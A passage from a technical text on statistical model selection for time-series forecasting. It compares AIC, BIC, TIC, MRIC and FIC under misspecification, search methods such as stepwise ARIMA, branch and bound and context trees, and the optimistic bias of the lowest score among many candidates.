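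| Observations | Error variance, one lag | Error variance, two lags |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.564 | 1.590 |
| 32 | 1.536 | 1.536 |
| 100 | 1.505 | 1.475 |
| 1,000 | 1.491 | 1.449 |
| No limit | 1.490 | 1.446 |

The wrong model stays ahead for longer when the data are noisier. If the variance of ε is 9, the break-even point is about 213 observations. If the variance is 1 and both models are on the list, AIC starts to favor the second lag at about 33 observations on average, close to the true break-even point. BIC does so only at about 130.

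### Closed and open model spaces

A model space is closed if it contains the true process and open if it does not. Even a simple process can make the space open. Hsu and colleagues describe a series that depends on its own previous value and on a predictor that follows a first-order moving average. The correct two-step forecast uses the predictor's entire past, so every model with finitely many lags of the predictor is wrong.

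When every candidate model is false, BIC's approximate model probabilities cannot be taken literally. They still add up to one, and as the series grows they usually concentrate on the candidate closest to the process that generated the data, even if that candidate is a poor approximation.

Hsu and colleagues also distinguish lists that grow with the sample from lists that stay fixed. The table combines their two classifications. A dash means they did not classify the criterion for that kind of list.

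| Criterion | Growing list, closed: consistent | Growing list, open: efficient | Fixed list, closed: consistent | Fixed list, open: efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | No | Yes | No | No |
| BIC | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| GAIC | No | Yes | No | No |
| GBIC | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| GBICp | – | – | Yes | No |
| Two-stage rules | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| MRIC | – | – | Yes | Yes |

GAIC, GBIC and GBICp are versions of AIC and BIC adjusted for misspecification. The two-stage rules, like the 2012 index described earlier, switch between BIC and AIC. MRIC is Hsu and colleagues' own misspecification-resistant information criterion.

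When every model on the list is wrong, AIC is efficient only if the list grows with the sample, because the proof requires the approximation error to vanish. Suppose the best model with k coefficients has an approximation error of 1/k² and an estimation error of k/n. The best number of coefficients is then about 6 at 100 observations and 27 at 10,000. A forecaster who caps the list at 5 coefficients loses almost nothing at 100 observations, where the total error is 0.090 instead of 0.088. At 10,000 observations, even if AIC picks the best of the five models, the total error is 0.0405, about ten times the 0.0041 possible with a longer list.

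AIC's mistakes also matter less when the list grows. AIC often includes a few unnecessary coefficients, which make little difference when the best model has dozens. On a fixed list, the best model may have only one or two, so an unnecessary coefficient raises the estimation error by a large proportion, however long the series is.

The "No" for AIC and BIC in the last column applies only when models tie for the smallest misspecification index. On a fixed list, Hsu and colleagues require an efficient criterion to find the model with the smallest misspecification index and, if several tie, the one among them with the smallest variability index. Huang and colleagues point out that when one model has the smallest misspecification index outright, comparing residual errors will find it in a large sample.

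### What Takeuchi's criterion corrects

Misspecification also makes AIC's penalty wrong. The correction of k assumes that the estimates vary from sample to sample as much as they would if the model were true. Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) estimates the actual variation:

TIC = −2 log L + 2 tr(J⁻¹K).

The score is the gradient of the log density with respect to the parameters. K measures how much the score varies across observations, and J measures how sharply the expected log density curves at its peak. For a correct model, J equals K, so the trace of J⁻¹K is k, the number of parameters.

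The earlier example estimated a mean from n normal observations, assuming a variance of 1. If the actual variance is 4, the sample average has an average squared error of 4/n instead of 1/n. Its log-likelihood is therefore too high by 2 on the original sample and too low by 2 on new data, a total of 4. AIC subtracts 1 for the single parameter, while TIC subtracts about 4 because J is 1 and K is 4.

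TIC corrects the estimate of how well a wrong model will predict, but it doesn't make the model any less wrong. Takeuchi derived it for independent observations, and it lacks the overlap terms that L_h includes for longer horizons. J and K are also hard to estimate from a short series, since each has 55 distinct entries for a model with 10 parameters.

### Choosing between equally wrong models

Among wrong models, the one with fewer parameters can have the larger estimation error. Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, constructed AR(6) processes in which each value is uncorrelated with the three before it. He compared a model that uses one of those three lags with a model that uses the other two. None of these lags improves the forecast, so the models differ only in estimation error. In one process with a variance of 1, estimating the single coefficient adds 26.3/n to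 the forecast error, while estimating the other two adds 5.3/n in total.

BIC picks the single lag with probability approaching one, and AIC picks the better pair of lags only 17% of the time. Findley drew 1,000 such processes at random, and in 577 of them at least one choice of lags produced this reversal. The comparison is artificial, since an AR(0) would beat both models, but it shows that counting parameters can rank the worse of two wrong models first.

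Another problem arises when two models use different predictors and have the same error variance but make different errors. The difference between their log-likelihoods is then random, and its typical size grows in proportion to √n. Penalties of 2 or log n per parameter are too small to affect the outcome, and Findley showed that AIC and BIC each pick either model with probability one half in large samples.

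MRIC replaces the parameter count with an estimate of L_h:

MRIC = residual mean square + (C_n/n) × estimated L_h.

The residual mean square estimates the misspecification index with a random error of order 1/√n. C_n/n must shrink more slowly than 1/√n, so that the second term can outweigh this error when two models have the same misspecification index. But C_n/n must still approach zero, so that the second term cannot outweigh a real difference in that index. The criterion therefore selects first on misspecification and then on variability. Hsu and colleagues use C_n = n^0.6 in their main simulations.

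In those simulations, y depends on two unrelated predictors, and each candidate uses only one of them. At two steps ahead, the candidates have the same misspecification index but different variability indexes. Over 1,000 simulated series of 200 observations, AIC and BIC selected the better model between 46% and 55% of the time, depending on the process, while MRIC selected it between 67% and 96% of the time. With 3,000 observations, MRIC's range rose to 80–100%, while AIC and BIC stayed near chance. At three steps ahead, where one candidate was clearly better, AIC and BIC selected it at least 99% of the time with 200 observations, and MRIC at least 93%.

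But finding the better candidate at two steps lowered the forecast error variance by at most about 0.3% at 200 observations, based on the published indexes. Leaving the correct model off the list raised it by 12% to 43%. A forecaster in this position would gain far more from adding a model with both predictors than from changing the criterion.

MRIC's heavy penalty can also favor a model that forecasts worse. In the two-lag example above, C_n = n^0.6 would favor the one-lag model on average until the series had about 5,800 observations, although the two-lag model forecasts better from about 32 observations onward. Hsu and colleagues show that a much lighter penalty is enough when the tied models are nested, and on real data they choose the exponent by testing it on earlier forecasts.

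Their first real series is a large insurer's monthly net sales of new life insurance policies from 1964 to 1980, and the candidate models are autoregressions of orders 1 to 15. The mean squared error of one-month forecasts was 0.0393 for MRIC, 0.0409 for AIC and 0.0533 for BIC. The best single order, chosen in hindsight, also gave 0.0393. BIC did much worse at every horizon tested, as the theory predicts if no low-order autoregression is true. MRIC's small lead over AIC may partly reflect the tuning of its exponent.

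Huang and colleagues have since proved that MRIC keeps its guarantee when volatility changes over time, as it does in most financial series. *A multivariate extension of the Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion* (Díaz Rubio, Giannerini and Goracci, 2022) extends MRIC to forecasting several series from one predictor. Díaz Rubio's doctoral thesis, *Model Selection and the Vectorial Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion in Multivariate Time Series* (2022), extends it to several predictors.

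### Adding a nonparametric candidate

MRIC still chooses only from the list. Another approach is to add a candidate that makes almost no assumptions and can show when the others are wrong. Hermansen, Hjort and Jullum do this in *Parametric or Nonparametric: The FIC Approach for Stationary Time Series* (written in 2015, posted in 2026), using the focused information criterion (FIC). The user first names a quantity of interest, called the focus. FIC then estimates the mean squared error of each model's estimate of the focus and selects the model with the smallest estimated error.

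The extra candidate estimates the focus directly from the data. If the focus is the covariance between values two periods apart, for example, it uses the sample covariance. This estimate has no approximation error in large samples, but it usually varies more than an estimate from a good parametric model. The scores are

FIC (nonparametric) = V_np,

FIC (parametric) = max(0, b² − V_b) + V_pm,

where V_np and V_pm are the estimated variances of the two estimates, b is the difference between them, and V_b is the estimated variance of that difference. Subtracting V_b is necessary because b would vary around zero even if the parametric model were right.

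Suppose the sample covariance is 0.50 with a variance of 0.04, a parametric model gives 0.20 with a variance of 0.01, and V_b is 0.03. The squared difference between the two estimates, b², is 0.09, so the parametric score is 0.09 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07. The nonparametric estimate has the lower score, 0.04, and is therefore preferred. If the parametric model had given 0.35, b² would be 0.0225, which is less than V_b. The bias term would then be zero, and the parametric model would be preferred with a score of 0.01.

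If a parametric model is biased for the focus, the chance of selecting it over the nonparametric candidate falls to zero as the series grows. A correct parametric model is still rejected in favor of the nonparametric candidate 15.7% of the time in large samples. AIC keeps a single unnecessary parameter at the same rate, because both rates are the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 2.

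Hermansen, Hjort and Jullum tested FIC on 5,000 simulated series of 100 observations from the AR(2) with coefficients 0.7 and −0.6. The candidates were autoregressions of orders 0, 1 and 2, a first-order moving average and the nonparametric estimate, and the focuses were covariances at different lags. FIC generally selected models with low error. The nonparametric estimate was never the best choice, but it was often close and came second at lags 1 and 3. Hermansen, Hjort and Jullum call this evidence far from conclusive. The true model was also on the list, so the simulation did not test the case the nonparametric estimate is meant for, where every parametric candidate is wrong.

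The method is also limited so far to covariances, correlations and similar features of a series, and the authors leave forecasts that depend on the latest observations to later work. AIC and BIC cannot score the nonparametric candidate at all, because it has no likelihood.

### When a wrong model is good enough

Forecasters often reply that all models are wrong and that a short list needs only one useful model. The two-lag example partly supports this. Even with unlimited data, dropping the second lag raises the error variance by only 3% and the root mean squared error by 1.5%, which few businesses would notice. Real forecasting comparisons also suggest that small pools of models can do well.

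The reply is strongest when the list contains a flexible family of models. Hermansen and colleagues note that autoregressions can approximate any stationary pattern of dependence, so a list of them can be adequate without containing the true process, provided the maximum order is high enough. In their cod liver series, autoregressions of orders 1 to 4, with and without a trend, gave almost the same forecast for the next year. The model with no dependence between years did much worse, with an estimated root mean squared error above 1.5 percentage points, so a list containing only that model would have been inadequate.

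That agreement weakened at longer horizons, so a wrong model may forecast next year well enough but not more distant years.

The process generating the data also has to stay stable. Hermansen and colleagues fitted a model of liver weight and winter sea temperature to the years 1921 to 2012 and tracked how its maximized log-likelihood accumulated over time. The path moved outside the range that would contain it 95% of the time if the parameters were constant, which suggests a change around 1990. A constant-parameter model can fit such a series reasonably well on average and still be out of date for the next forecast.

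Unlike AIC or BIC, a check of forecast errors can reject every model on the list, and it doesn't require knowing the true model. Hermansen and colleagues divided each one-year forecast error from 1900 to 2012 by its predicted standard deviation. If the model is adequate, the scaled errors should look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The scaled errors from their AR(2) model with a trend roughly did.

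## Searching without fitting every model

When there are too many models to fit them all, a program has to choose from the ones it does fit. Search procedures differ in how many models they need to fit and whether they guarantee that no unfitted model would have scored lower.

### Stepwise search for ARIMA models

The automatic ARIMA routine that chooses d with a unit-root test finds the other orders by stepwise search. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, describe the algorithm:

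1. Test whether the series is stationary. If the test rejects stationarity, difference the series and test again. For seasonal data, a separate test settles D first.
2. Fit four starting models. For nonseasonal data these are ARIMA(2,d,2), (0,d,0), (1,d,0) and (0,d,1). The one with the lowest AIC becomes the current model.
3. Fit the current model's neighbors. A neighbor changes p, q, P or Q by one, changes p and q together or P and Q together by one each, or adds or removes the constant.
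4. If a neighbor scores lower, make it the current model and repeat step 3. Stop when no neighbor does.

In most unit-root tests, the null hypothesis is that the series needs differencing. Hyndman and Khandakar use tests with the opposite null hypothesis because they believe too much differencing harms forecasts.

A seasonal model has at most 17 neighbors, so a search that passes through four current models needs at most 4 + 4 × 17 = 72 fits. With the default limits of 5 for p and q and 2 for P and Q, the full list has 324 combinations of orders, or 648 models if each combination is tried with and without a constant.

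*Estimating the ARMA orders* traces a run on 1,000 values simulated from an AR(2) model. The table gives the AICc of the models around the stopping point, all of which include a constant.

| | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 2842.8 | 2825.4 | 2827.4 | 2829.4 |
| p = 2 | 2823.8 | 2825.2 | 2824.9 | 2826.5 |
| p = 3 | 2826.2 | rejected | 2830.2 | 2825.8 |

The best starting model was ARMA(2,2), at 2824.9. None of the eight models around it scored lower, and neither did the version without a constant, so the search stopped after 14 fits. A full search of 42 models found the AR(2), at 2823.8, which is two steps from ARMA(2,2). Of the three models between them, ARMA(2,1) and ARMA(1,1) score 0.4 and 0.6 higher than ARMA(2,2), and the routine rejected ARMA(3,1), as it does any model that fails to fit or is nearly unstable.

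These scores use a fast approximation to the likelihood. After exact refits, the AR(2) was ahead by 3.7, a gap that many analysts would take seriously. But the two models forecast almost identically, so missing the minimum in the search made very little difference. The AR(2) gives the last two values weights of 0.768 and 0.139. The extra lagged terms in the ARMA(2,2) nearly cancel, so rewriting it in the same form gives weights of 0.766 and 0.127, then 0.010 and smaller weights on older values.

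### Stepwise search over predictors

For a subset class, forward selection starts with no predictors and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the score most. Backward selection starts with all of them and removes one at a time. With 24 lags, either needs at most 301 fits, compared with 16.8 million for an exhaustive search. The orthogonal greedy algorithm is closely related to forward selection, but adds whichever predictor is most correlated with the current errors.

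Forward selection can miss predictors that are useful only together. Suppose sales respond to the monthly change in an interest rate, and the candidates are this month's rate and last month's, which have a correlation of 0.98. If the change explains half the variance of sales, each rate alone explains only 0.5%. With 100 observations, the pair would lower the fit term by about 69, but in about half of samples neither rate alone lowers it by the 2 points AIC requires. Forward selection then stops with an empty model. Backward selection starts with both rates and keeps them, but it needs enough data to fit the full model.

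Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025), in *What is in the model?*, compared several search methods under both AIC and BIC. They simulated regressions with 6 or 50 candidate predictors, half of which belonged in the true model. They varied the sample size up to 6,400 and the correlation between predictors from 0 to 0.9, and simulated 100 datasets for each combination of settings. Six predictors give only 64 models, few enough to search exhaustively, but 50 give about 10^15, so they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of models, recombines and mutates them, and sometimes accepts a worse score to escape a local optimum.

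They also tried the lasso, which fits all the predictors at once and penalizes the total size of the coefficients, setting some to exactly zero. Varying the penalty produces a sequence of models to compare using AIC, BIC or cross-validation.

The table shows the highest rate at which each method found exactly the true model, and the lowest share of false predictors among those it selected. Most methods achieved these results only in large samples.

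| Method | True model found, 6 predictors | False share, 6 predictors | True model found, 50 predictors | False share, 50 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC, exhaustive or genetic | 100% | 0% | near 100% | 0% |
| BIC, lasso path | 100% | 0% | near 100% | depends on correlation |
| AIC or BIC, stepwise | 90% | 3% | below 100% | 4% |
| AIC, exhaustive or genetic | 69% | 10% | near 0% | 13% |
| Lasso with cross-validation | 23% | 30% | near 0% | 30% |

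With 50 predictors, AIC almost never selects the correct model, and a more thorough search wouldn't help because the model with the lowest AIC usually includes unnecessary coefficients. AIC keeps each unnecessary coefficient about 16% of the time, so the chance of leaving out all 25 is about 0.84^25, or 1%.

With six predictors, stepwise AIC found the true model more often than exhaustive AIC, even though the exhaustive search always reaches a score at least as low. The two searches should nearly agree when predictors are uncorrelated, so part of the gap may be due to how the stepwise routine was set up.

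Correlation between predictors matters more for forecasters, because neighboring lags of a series are usually correlated. In the 50-predictor simulations, correlation made the lasso path with BIC much worse at recovering the true predictors, but it hurt the genetic search with BIC much less. But these were regressions on independent observations, and Xu and colleagues did not measure forecast accuracy.

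### Ruling out models without fitting them

Branch and bound is guaranteed to find the lowest score without fitting every model. It relies on the fact that removing a parameter can't improve the maximized likelihood, because the smaller model is the larger one with that parameter set to zero.

Furnival and Wilson used this fact in 1974 to find the best regression of each size. AIC and BIC look harder to bound, because removing a parameter also lowers the penalty and the score can move either way. Vanhoefer, Körner and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable branch-and-bound model selection with non-monotonic criteria*, get around this by bounding the fit and computing the penalty exactly. If the program has fitted a parent model, then any submodel with k parameters satisfies

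AIC(submodel) ≥ −2 log L(parent) + 2k.

If the right-hand side exceeds the best AIC found so far, the submodel can't win, and the program skips it. Solving for k turns the condition into a limit on size. The program can skip every submodel with

k > k(parent) − [AIC(parent) − AIC(best)]/2.

For BIC, log n replaces the 2 in the denominator. The worse the parent scores, the more of its submodels the program can discard.

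For the cod liver series, fitting the AR(5) can rule out many other models without fitting them. Suppose the candidates are all 32 subsets of its five lags. No subset can have a lower fit term than the AR(5)'s 354.9, so a subset with k parameters has an AIC of at least 354.9 + 2k. To beat the best AIC so far, the AR(2)'s 363.5, it can have at most four parameters: the mean, the noise scale and two lags. That rules out 16 of the 32 subsets. BIC adds about 5 per parameter, and the score to beat is the AR(1)'s 372.9, so only subsets with at most one lag remain, which rules out 26.

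Vanhoefer and colleagues illustrate the full procedure with a chemical system that has three optional processes: inflow of a substance, its conversion into a second one, and degradation when the two meet. Including or omitting each process gives eight models, and backward selection with the bound fits four of them.

| Processes included | −2 log L | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −26.2 | −16.2 |
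| Inflow and conversion | −25.2 | −17.2 |
| Inflow and degradation | 43.4 | 51.4 |
| Conversion and degradation | 54.1 | 62.1 |

The best score is −17.2. The model with inflow and degradation has a fit term of 43.4, so all its submodels must score above 43.4. That rules out inflow alone, degradation alone and the empty model. In the same way, the last row rules out conversion alone. The program has fitted or excluded all eight models, which proves that the model with inflow and conversion is the best. Ordinary backward selection found the same model after six fits, but it could not rule out the two models it had not fitted.

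On a larger simulated problem with 16 optional processes and 65,536 models, the savings were much bigger.

| Search | Models fitted | Processor hours | Found the lowest AIC | Proved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 121 | 0.3 | No | No |
| Backward | 127 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound | 72 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Exhaustive | 65,536 | 250.6 | Yes | Yes |

The largest test used real data on chemical modifications of a protein, with 32 optional rates and therefore 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, models. A heuristic search first fitted 1,077 models and found a good one. The bound then excluded 99.98% of the class, and the program finished after 710,655 fits and 26.9 processor days. The model found by the heuristic search was the best in the class.

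Vanhoefer and colleagues report that their search was more than 6,000 times faster than fitting every model, which they estimate would take 445 processor years. Nobody ran that exhaustive search with their fitting method. They multiplied the average time per fit by the number of models, so the speedup is the ratio of all 4.3 billion models to the 710,655 that the program fitted. The true speedup is probably larger, because most of the fitted models were small and quick to fit.

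### When the bound works well

These examples have strong effects and little noise. Time series often have weaker effects and more noise. Suppose 5 of 24 lags matter and the series has 1,000 observations. The other 19 lags improve the full model's fit term by about 19 on average just by fitting noise, which loosens the bound. Once the program has fitted the full model and the correct five-lag model, it can exclude only subsets with 15 or more lags under AIC, leaving about 14 million of the 16.8 million subsets. Under BIC, it can exclude subsets with 8 or more lags, leaving about 536,000.

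Fitting models that lack an important lag rules out far more subsets. The program can fit five more models, each omitting one of the five important lags and keeping all the others. If each omission raises the fit term by more than about 54, no subset that lacks an important lag can win under either criterion. After seven fits in total, about 262,000 subsets remain under AIC but only 191 under BIC. The class and the data are the same in both cases, so the search is easier under BIC because its penalty is heavier. Stronger effects would also make the search easier.

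The guarantee also depends on every fit reaching the true maximum of the likelihood. If the numerical search for a parent model stops short of that maximum, the model's fit term is too high, and the program may discard the submodel with the best criterion value. This is a concern for ARIMA models because maximum likelihood routines sometimes fail on the larger ones, which branch and bound fits first. Least-squares regressions don't have this problem.

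Memory also limits the search. With 32 optional terms, marking each of the 2^32 models as open or excluded takes about half a gigabyte. Each further term doubles that, so 40 terms would need about 137 gigabytes. A program could instead store only the rules that exclude whole groups of submodels.

Forecasters who want more than one model can add a margin to the best score in the bound. With a margin of 10, for example, the search returns every model within 10 AIC points of the best one, but it has to fit more models.

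### Mixed-integer optimization

For regressions, including autoregressions fitted by least squares, a general-purpose solver can do the branching. The forecaster gives each predictor a switch that is 0 or 1, forces the coefficient to zero when the switch is 0, and limits how many switches can be on. The solver minimizes the squared error under these rules. It first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the error. It then sets the switches to 0 or 1 one at a time, discarding any branch whose lower bound is above the best error found so far.

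One run of the solver gives the best subset of a given size. Since all subsets of the same size have the same penalty, the forecaster can run the solver once per size, add the penalties and take the lowest total. Even when stopped early, the solver provides a bound on how far its best solution could be from the optimum, which stepwise search can't do.

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2016), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, solved problems with hundreds of predictors and thousands of observations to proven optimality within minutes. With thousands of predictors and hundreds of observations, they found near-optimal solutions about as quickly. ARIMA models with lagged errors don't fit this approach as easily, because their likelihood isn't a quadratic function of the coefficients.

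### How hard the worst case is

Finding the best regression with a given number of predictors is NP-hard, so no exact method can run in polynomial time on every dataset unless P equals NP, which is unproven and widely doubted. *Variable Selection is Hard* (2014) shows, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that even approximate answers are hard to find. This holds even if the algorithm may both use more predictors than the best model and fit less accurately.

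More precise claims about the running time have become less secure. In *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression*, Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021) proved that if either of two conjectures holds, choosing the best k of N predictors takes about N^k steps in the worst case, no better than brute force. The first conjecture is that, in a network of N nodes, finding the lowest-weight group of k nodes that are all linked to each other takes about N^k steps.

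*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) disproves that conjecture with an algorithm, discovered by the AI model Claude, that finds the shortest paths between all pairs of n nodes in about n^2.9995 steps instead of n^3. The same algorithm can find the lowest-weight triangle in a network, and the search for larger groups can be reduced to this problem. For k = 6, each linked pair of nodes is treated as one node, so a group of six becomes a triangle of pairs. There are at most N² pairs, so the search takes about N^5.999 steps instead of N^6.

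This tiny improvement doesn't give a faster way to select predictors. As *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) explains for similar results, the proofs connecting the problems remain correct but are no longer evidence that the problems are hard. The N^k bound now depends on Gupte and Vaikuntanathan's second, separate conjecture, which is about finding the closest point in a lattice.

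Other bounds have also lost the assumptions they relied on. One, for noiseless data, assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Cook (2026) reports a refutation in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. That refutation also rules out the stronger version of the hypothesis that Gupte and Vaikuntanathan assumed in their bounds for other error measures, such as absolute error. An older and weaker bound, N^(k/2), relied on a conjecture about sums of k numbers, which Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) disproved for odd k in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*. NP-hardness is unaffected because it doesn't require any of these conjectures.

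Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard the search will be for a particular series. The hard datasets in these proofs have predictors constructed to encode network and lattice problems, and there is no reason to expect lagged sales to resemble those predictors.

### Context trees: an enormous class that is easy to search

Some classes are easy to search exactly even though they are far larger than any subset class discussed so far. Context trees, which model series of symbols, are the clearest example. Suppose a forecaster records only whether demand rose or fell each day. A context tree specifies how much of the recent past to use in predicting the next symbol. After a rise, the prediction might depend only on that rise, while after a fall it also depends on the day before the fall. This tree has three endpoints, or leaves, each with its own probability that demand rises next.

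The number of possible trees grows doubly exponentially with the maximum depth. Each tree is either a single leaf or a split with a smaller tree on each side, so the count at each depth is the square of the previous count, plus one. The count is 1 at depth 0, then 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330, and it reaches about 10^181 by depth 10.

Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Context Trees*, show how to find the most probable tree in time proportional to the length of the series. For each context s, meaning a particular recent history, the program counts the rises and falls that followed it. With a rises and b falls, the evidence at that context is

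P(s) = [½ × 3/2 × … × (a − ½)] × [½ × 3/2 × … × (b − ½)] / (a + b)!,

which averages the likelihood over all possible probabilities of a rise, using a standard prior. The prior on trees stops at each context with probability β and splits with probability 1 − β. Working from the deepest contexts back to the root, the program calculates

M(s) = max{β P(s), (1 − β) M(s, rise) M(s, fall)},

where the two terms on the right are the best values for the contexts that look one day further back. At the maximum depth, M(s) is just P(s). The program records which option won at each context, and these choices give the best tree.

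Suppose a rise followed 8 of 10 rises and 2 of 10 falls. Without a split, the counts are 10 rises and 10 falls, and the evidence P is 1.68 × 10^−7. With a split on the previous move, each side has an evidence of 0.00164, and their product is 2.68 × 10^−6. If β is one half, the prior favors neither option, so splitting is about 16 times as probable as not splitting.

The recursion works because the best tree after a rise doesn't depend on which tree the program chooses after a fall, so the program can choose each one separately instead of trying every combination. At depth 10 there are only 2,047 contexts, and each new observation changes the counts for 11 of them. The same recursion could minimize AIC or BIC, since both the log-likelihood and the penalty are sums over the leaves. Similarly, in a vector autoregression with uncorrelated errors, each equation can be selected separately.

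The difficulty of the search depends on whether the score splits into parts that a program can optimize separately, so the number of models is a poor guide to it. Searching the 10^181 trees takes 2,047 local calculations, while searching the 4.3 billion models of protein data took 710,655 full fits, even with branch and bound.

Reducing sales to rises and falls discards most of the information a forecaster needs. *The Bayesian Context Trees State Space Model for Time Series Modelling and Forecasting* (Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis, 2023) avoids much of this loss by attaching a separate autoregression to each leaf of a context tree. The tree determines which autoregression to use, and the forecasts are numbers.

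### Kernel grammars: a recursive class without a shortcut

A class of models can have a recursive definition and still be hard to search. A Gaussian process treats the values of a series as jointly normal, and a function called a kernel gives the covariance between any two dates. One kernel produces straight trends, another repeating cycles and another smooth wandering. Adding or multiplying kernels gives new ones, so a model can be a trend plus a cycle, or a trend multiplied by a cycle, which describes seasonal swings that grow. These rules form a grammar, and every expression in it is a candidate model.

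With three basic kernels and two operations, there are 18 ways to write an expression with two kernels, 216 with three and 54,432 with five, although some are equivalent. There are far fewer expressions than context trees, but the score can't be split into parts that are computed separately. Changing one kernel changes the covariance between every pair of dates, so the program must recompute the whole likelihood, which takes time proportional to n³ for n observations.

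*Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) uses a greedy search scored by BIC. Much like forward selection, the search extends the best kernel expression found so far and can get stuck at a local optimum.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that instead tracks many expressions at once. It begins with a small part of the series and a set of random expressions, called particles. As it adds observations, it gives more weight to the particles that predicted them well, then copies the heavily weighted ones and drops the others. It also makes random changes to the remaining particles, such as replacing part of an expression, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the particles representative of the posterior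 distribution.

This method ran 10 to 100 times faster than earlier random and greedy searches of the same model class. Saad, Patton and colleagues tested it on 1,428 monthly economic and business series from the M3 forecasting competition. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of widely used statistical and neural methods over several horizons. But there is no proof that the expression it finds is the best one. It also averages the forecasts of its particles, so we can't tell from the test how much of the accuracy came from better search.

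### The lowest score and the best forecast

Even a complete search may improve forecasts only slightly. An example from OTexts uses monthly sales of corticosteroid drugs in Australia. The default stepwise search chose ARIMA(2,1,0)(0,1,1), where the second set of orders is seasonal, and a longer search without the shortcuts chose ARIMA(2,1,3)(0,1,1). When fitted to data up to June 2006, the two models forecast the next two years with root mean squared errors of 0.0630 and 0.0628.

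The best of the 16 models tested, ARIMA(3,0,1)(1,1,1), had an error of 0.0619. Neither search could have chosen it, because both had already fixed one ordinary difference and one seasonal difference, and this model has only the seasonal one. The differences in accuracy are small, and one test period isn't enough to determine which model is best. Still, fitting more models improved accuracy less than a different choice of d, the number of ordinary differences, might have.

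## Why the best score among many candidates is too optimistic

Even with enough computing power to score every model on a long list, a forecaster would still be misled by the lowest score. AIC is right on average only for a model fixed in advance. When the forecaster picks the lowest of many scores, a model whose score is too low by chance is more likely to be chosen. Selection-induced bias is the amount by which this makes the chosen model's score overstate its true performance.

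### How the bias grows with the list

Suppose every model on a list forecasts equally well, and each AIC differs from its correct value by an independent, normally distributed error. The model with the lowest AIC is then the one with the most negative error. The table gives the average size of that error in standard deviations, and in AIC points if the standard deviation is 4.

| Models | Winner's error, standard deviations | Winner's error, AIC points |
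|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 19 |

With 100 models, the best score is 10 points too low on average, a margin that would look decisive between two models chosen in advance. The bias keeps growing as models are added, but slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the log of the number of models.

Real candidates are rarely independent. Two autoregressions that differ by one lag are fitted to the same data and make nearly the same forecasts, so their scores tend to be wrong in the same direction. An error that all the scores share can't affect which model is selected. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the bias for 1,000 models falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.0, about the same as for four independent models.

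The bias therefore depends on how many distinct ways the candidates can fit noise, so the number of candidates is a poor measure of it.

### Twenty useless lags

Suppose a series of 100 observations is pure noise, and the forecaster considers every possible subset of 20 candidate lags. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the lags are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated in the sample. The amount each lag improves the fit then doesn't depend on which others are in the model, so searching the million or so subsets amounts to deciding separately whether to include each of the 20 lags.

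AIC includes a useless lag, like any other superfluous parameter, about 16% of the time, and BIC does so about 3% of the time at 100 observations. For all 20 lags together, the table uses the more precise rates that *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) derives for AIC and *Bridging AIC and BIC* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2015) gives for BIC.

| 20 useless lags, 100 observations | AIC | BIC |
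|---|---|---|
| Chance of admitting a given lag | 15.7% | 3.2% |
| Chance of admitting at least one | 97% | 48% |
| Average number admitted | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Increase in error variance on new data | 11.4% | 4.1% |

The last row is large because the selected lags are the ones with the largest estimated coefficients, though their true values are all zero. On average, the winning subset's AIC is 5.2 points lower (better) than that of the correct model, which has no lags, but its −2 log-likelihood on 100 new observations is 11.4 points higher (worse). The selection-induced bias is the sum of these two differences, 16.6 points.

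BIC's stricter threshold helps, but it still admits many useless terms when the candidate list is long enough. With 100 observations, it would admit about 32 of 1,000 useless terms. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the terms are orthogonal, and 1,000 terms can't all be orthogonal over 100 observations.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because BIC's consistency assumes that the list of candidates stays fixed as the series grows. If there are always as many useless terms as observations, the rates from Ding and colleagues imply that BIC admits about 3 useless terms at 100 observations, 9 at 1,000 and 24 at 10,000.

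*Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) treats this as a problem of extreme values. To be selected, the true model must score better than every model with one superfluous term, including the one whose extra term fits the noise best. The largest improvement in the fit term has a median of about 4.5 with 20 useless terms, 7.3 with 100, and 11.5 with 1,000. However many terms there are, AIC's penalty for the extra term is 2, and BIC's is 4.6 at 100 observations. The paper uses this calculation to build a penalty that grows with the number of candidate terms.

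### Why nested lists are safer

AIC does much better when the same lags form a nested class, in which a model can include a lag only if it includes all the shorter ones. If lag 7 happens to fit the noise well, a subset search can add it alone for a penalty of 2, but a nested search has to add lags 1 to 6 as well, for a total penalty of 14.

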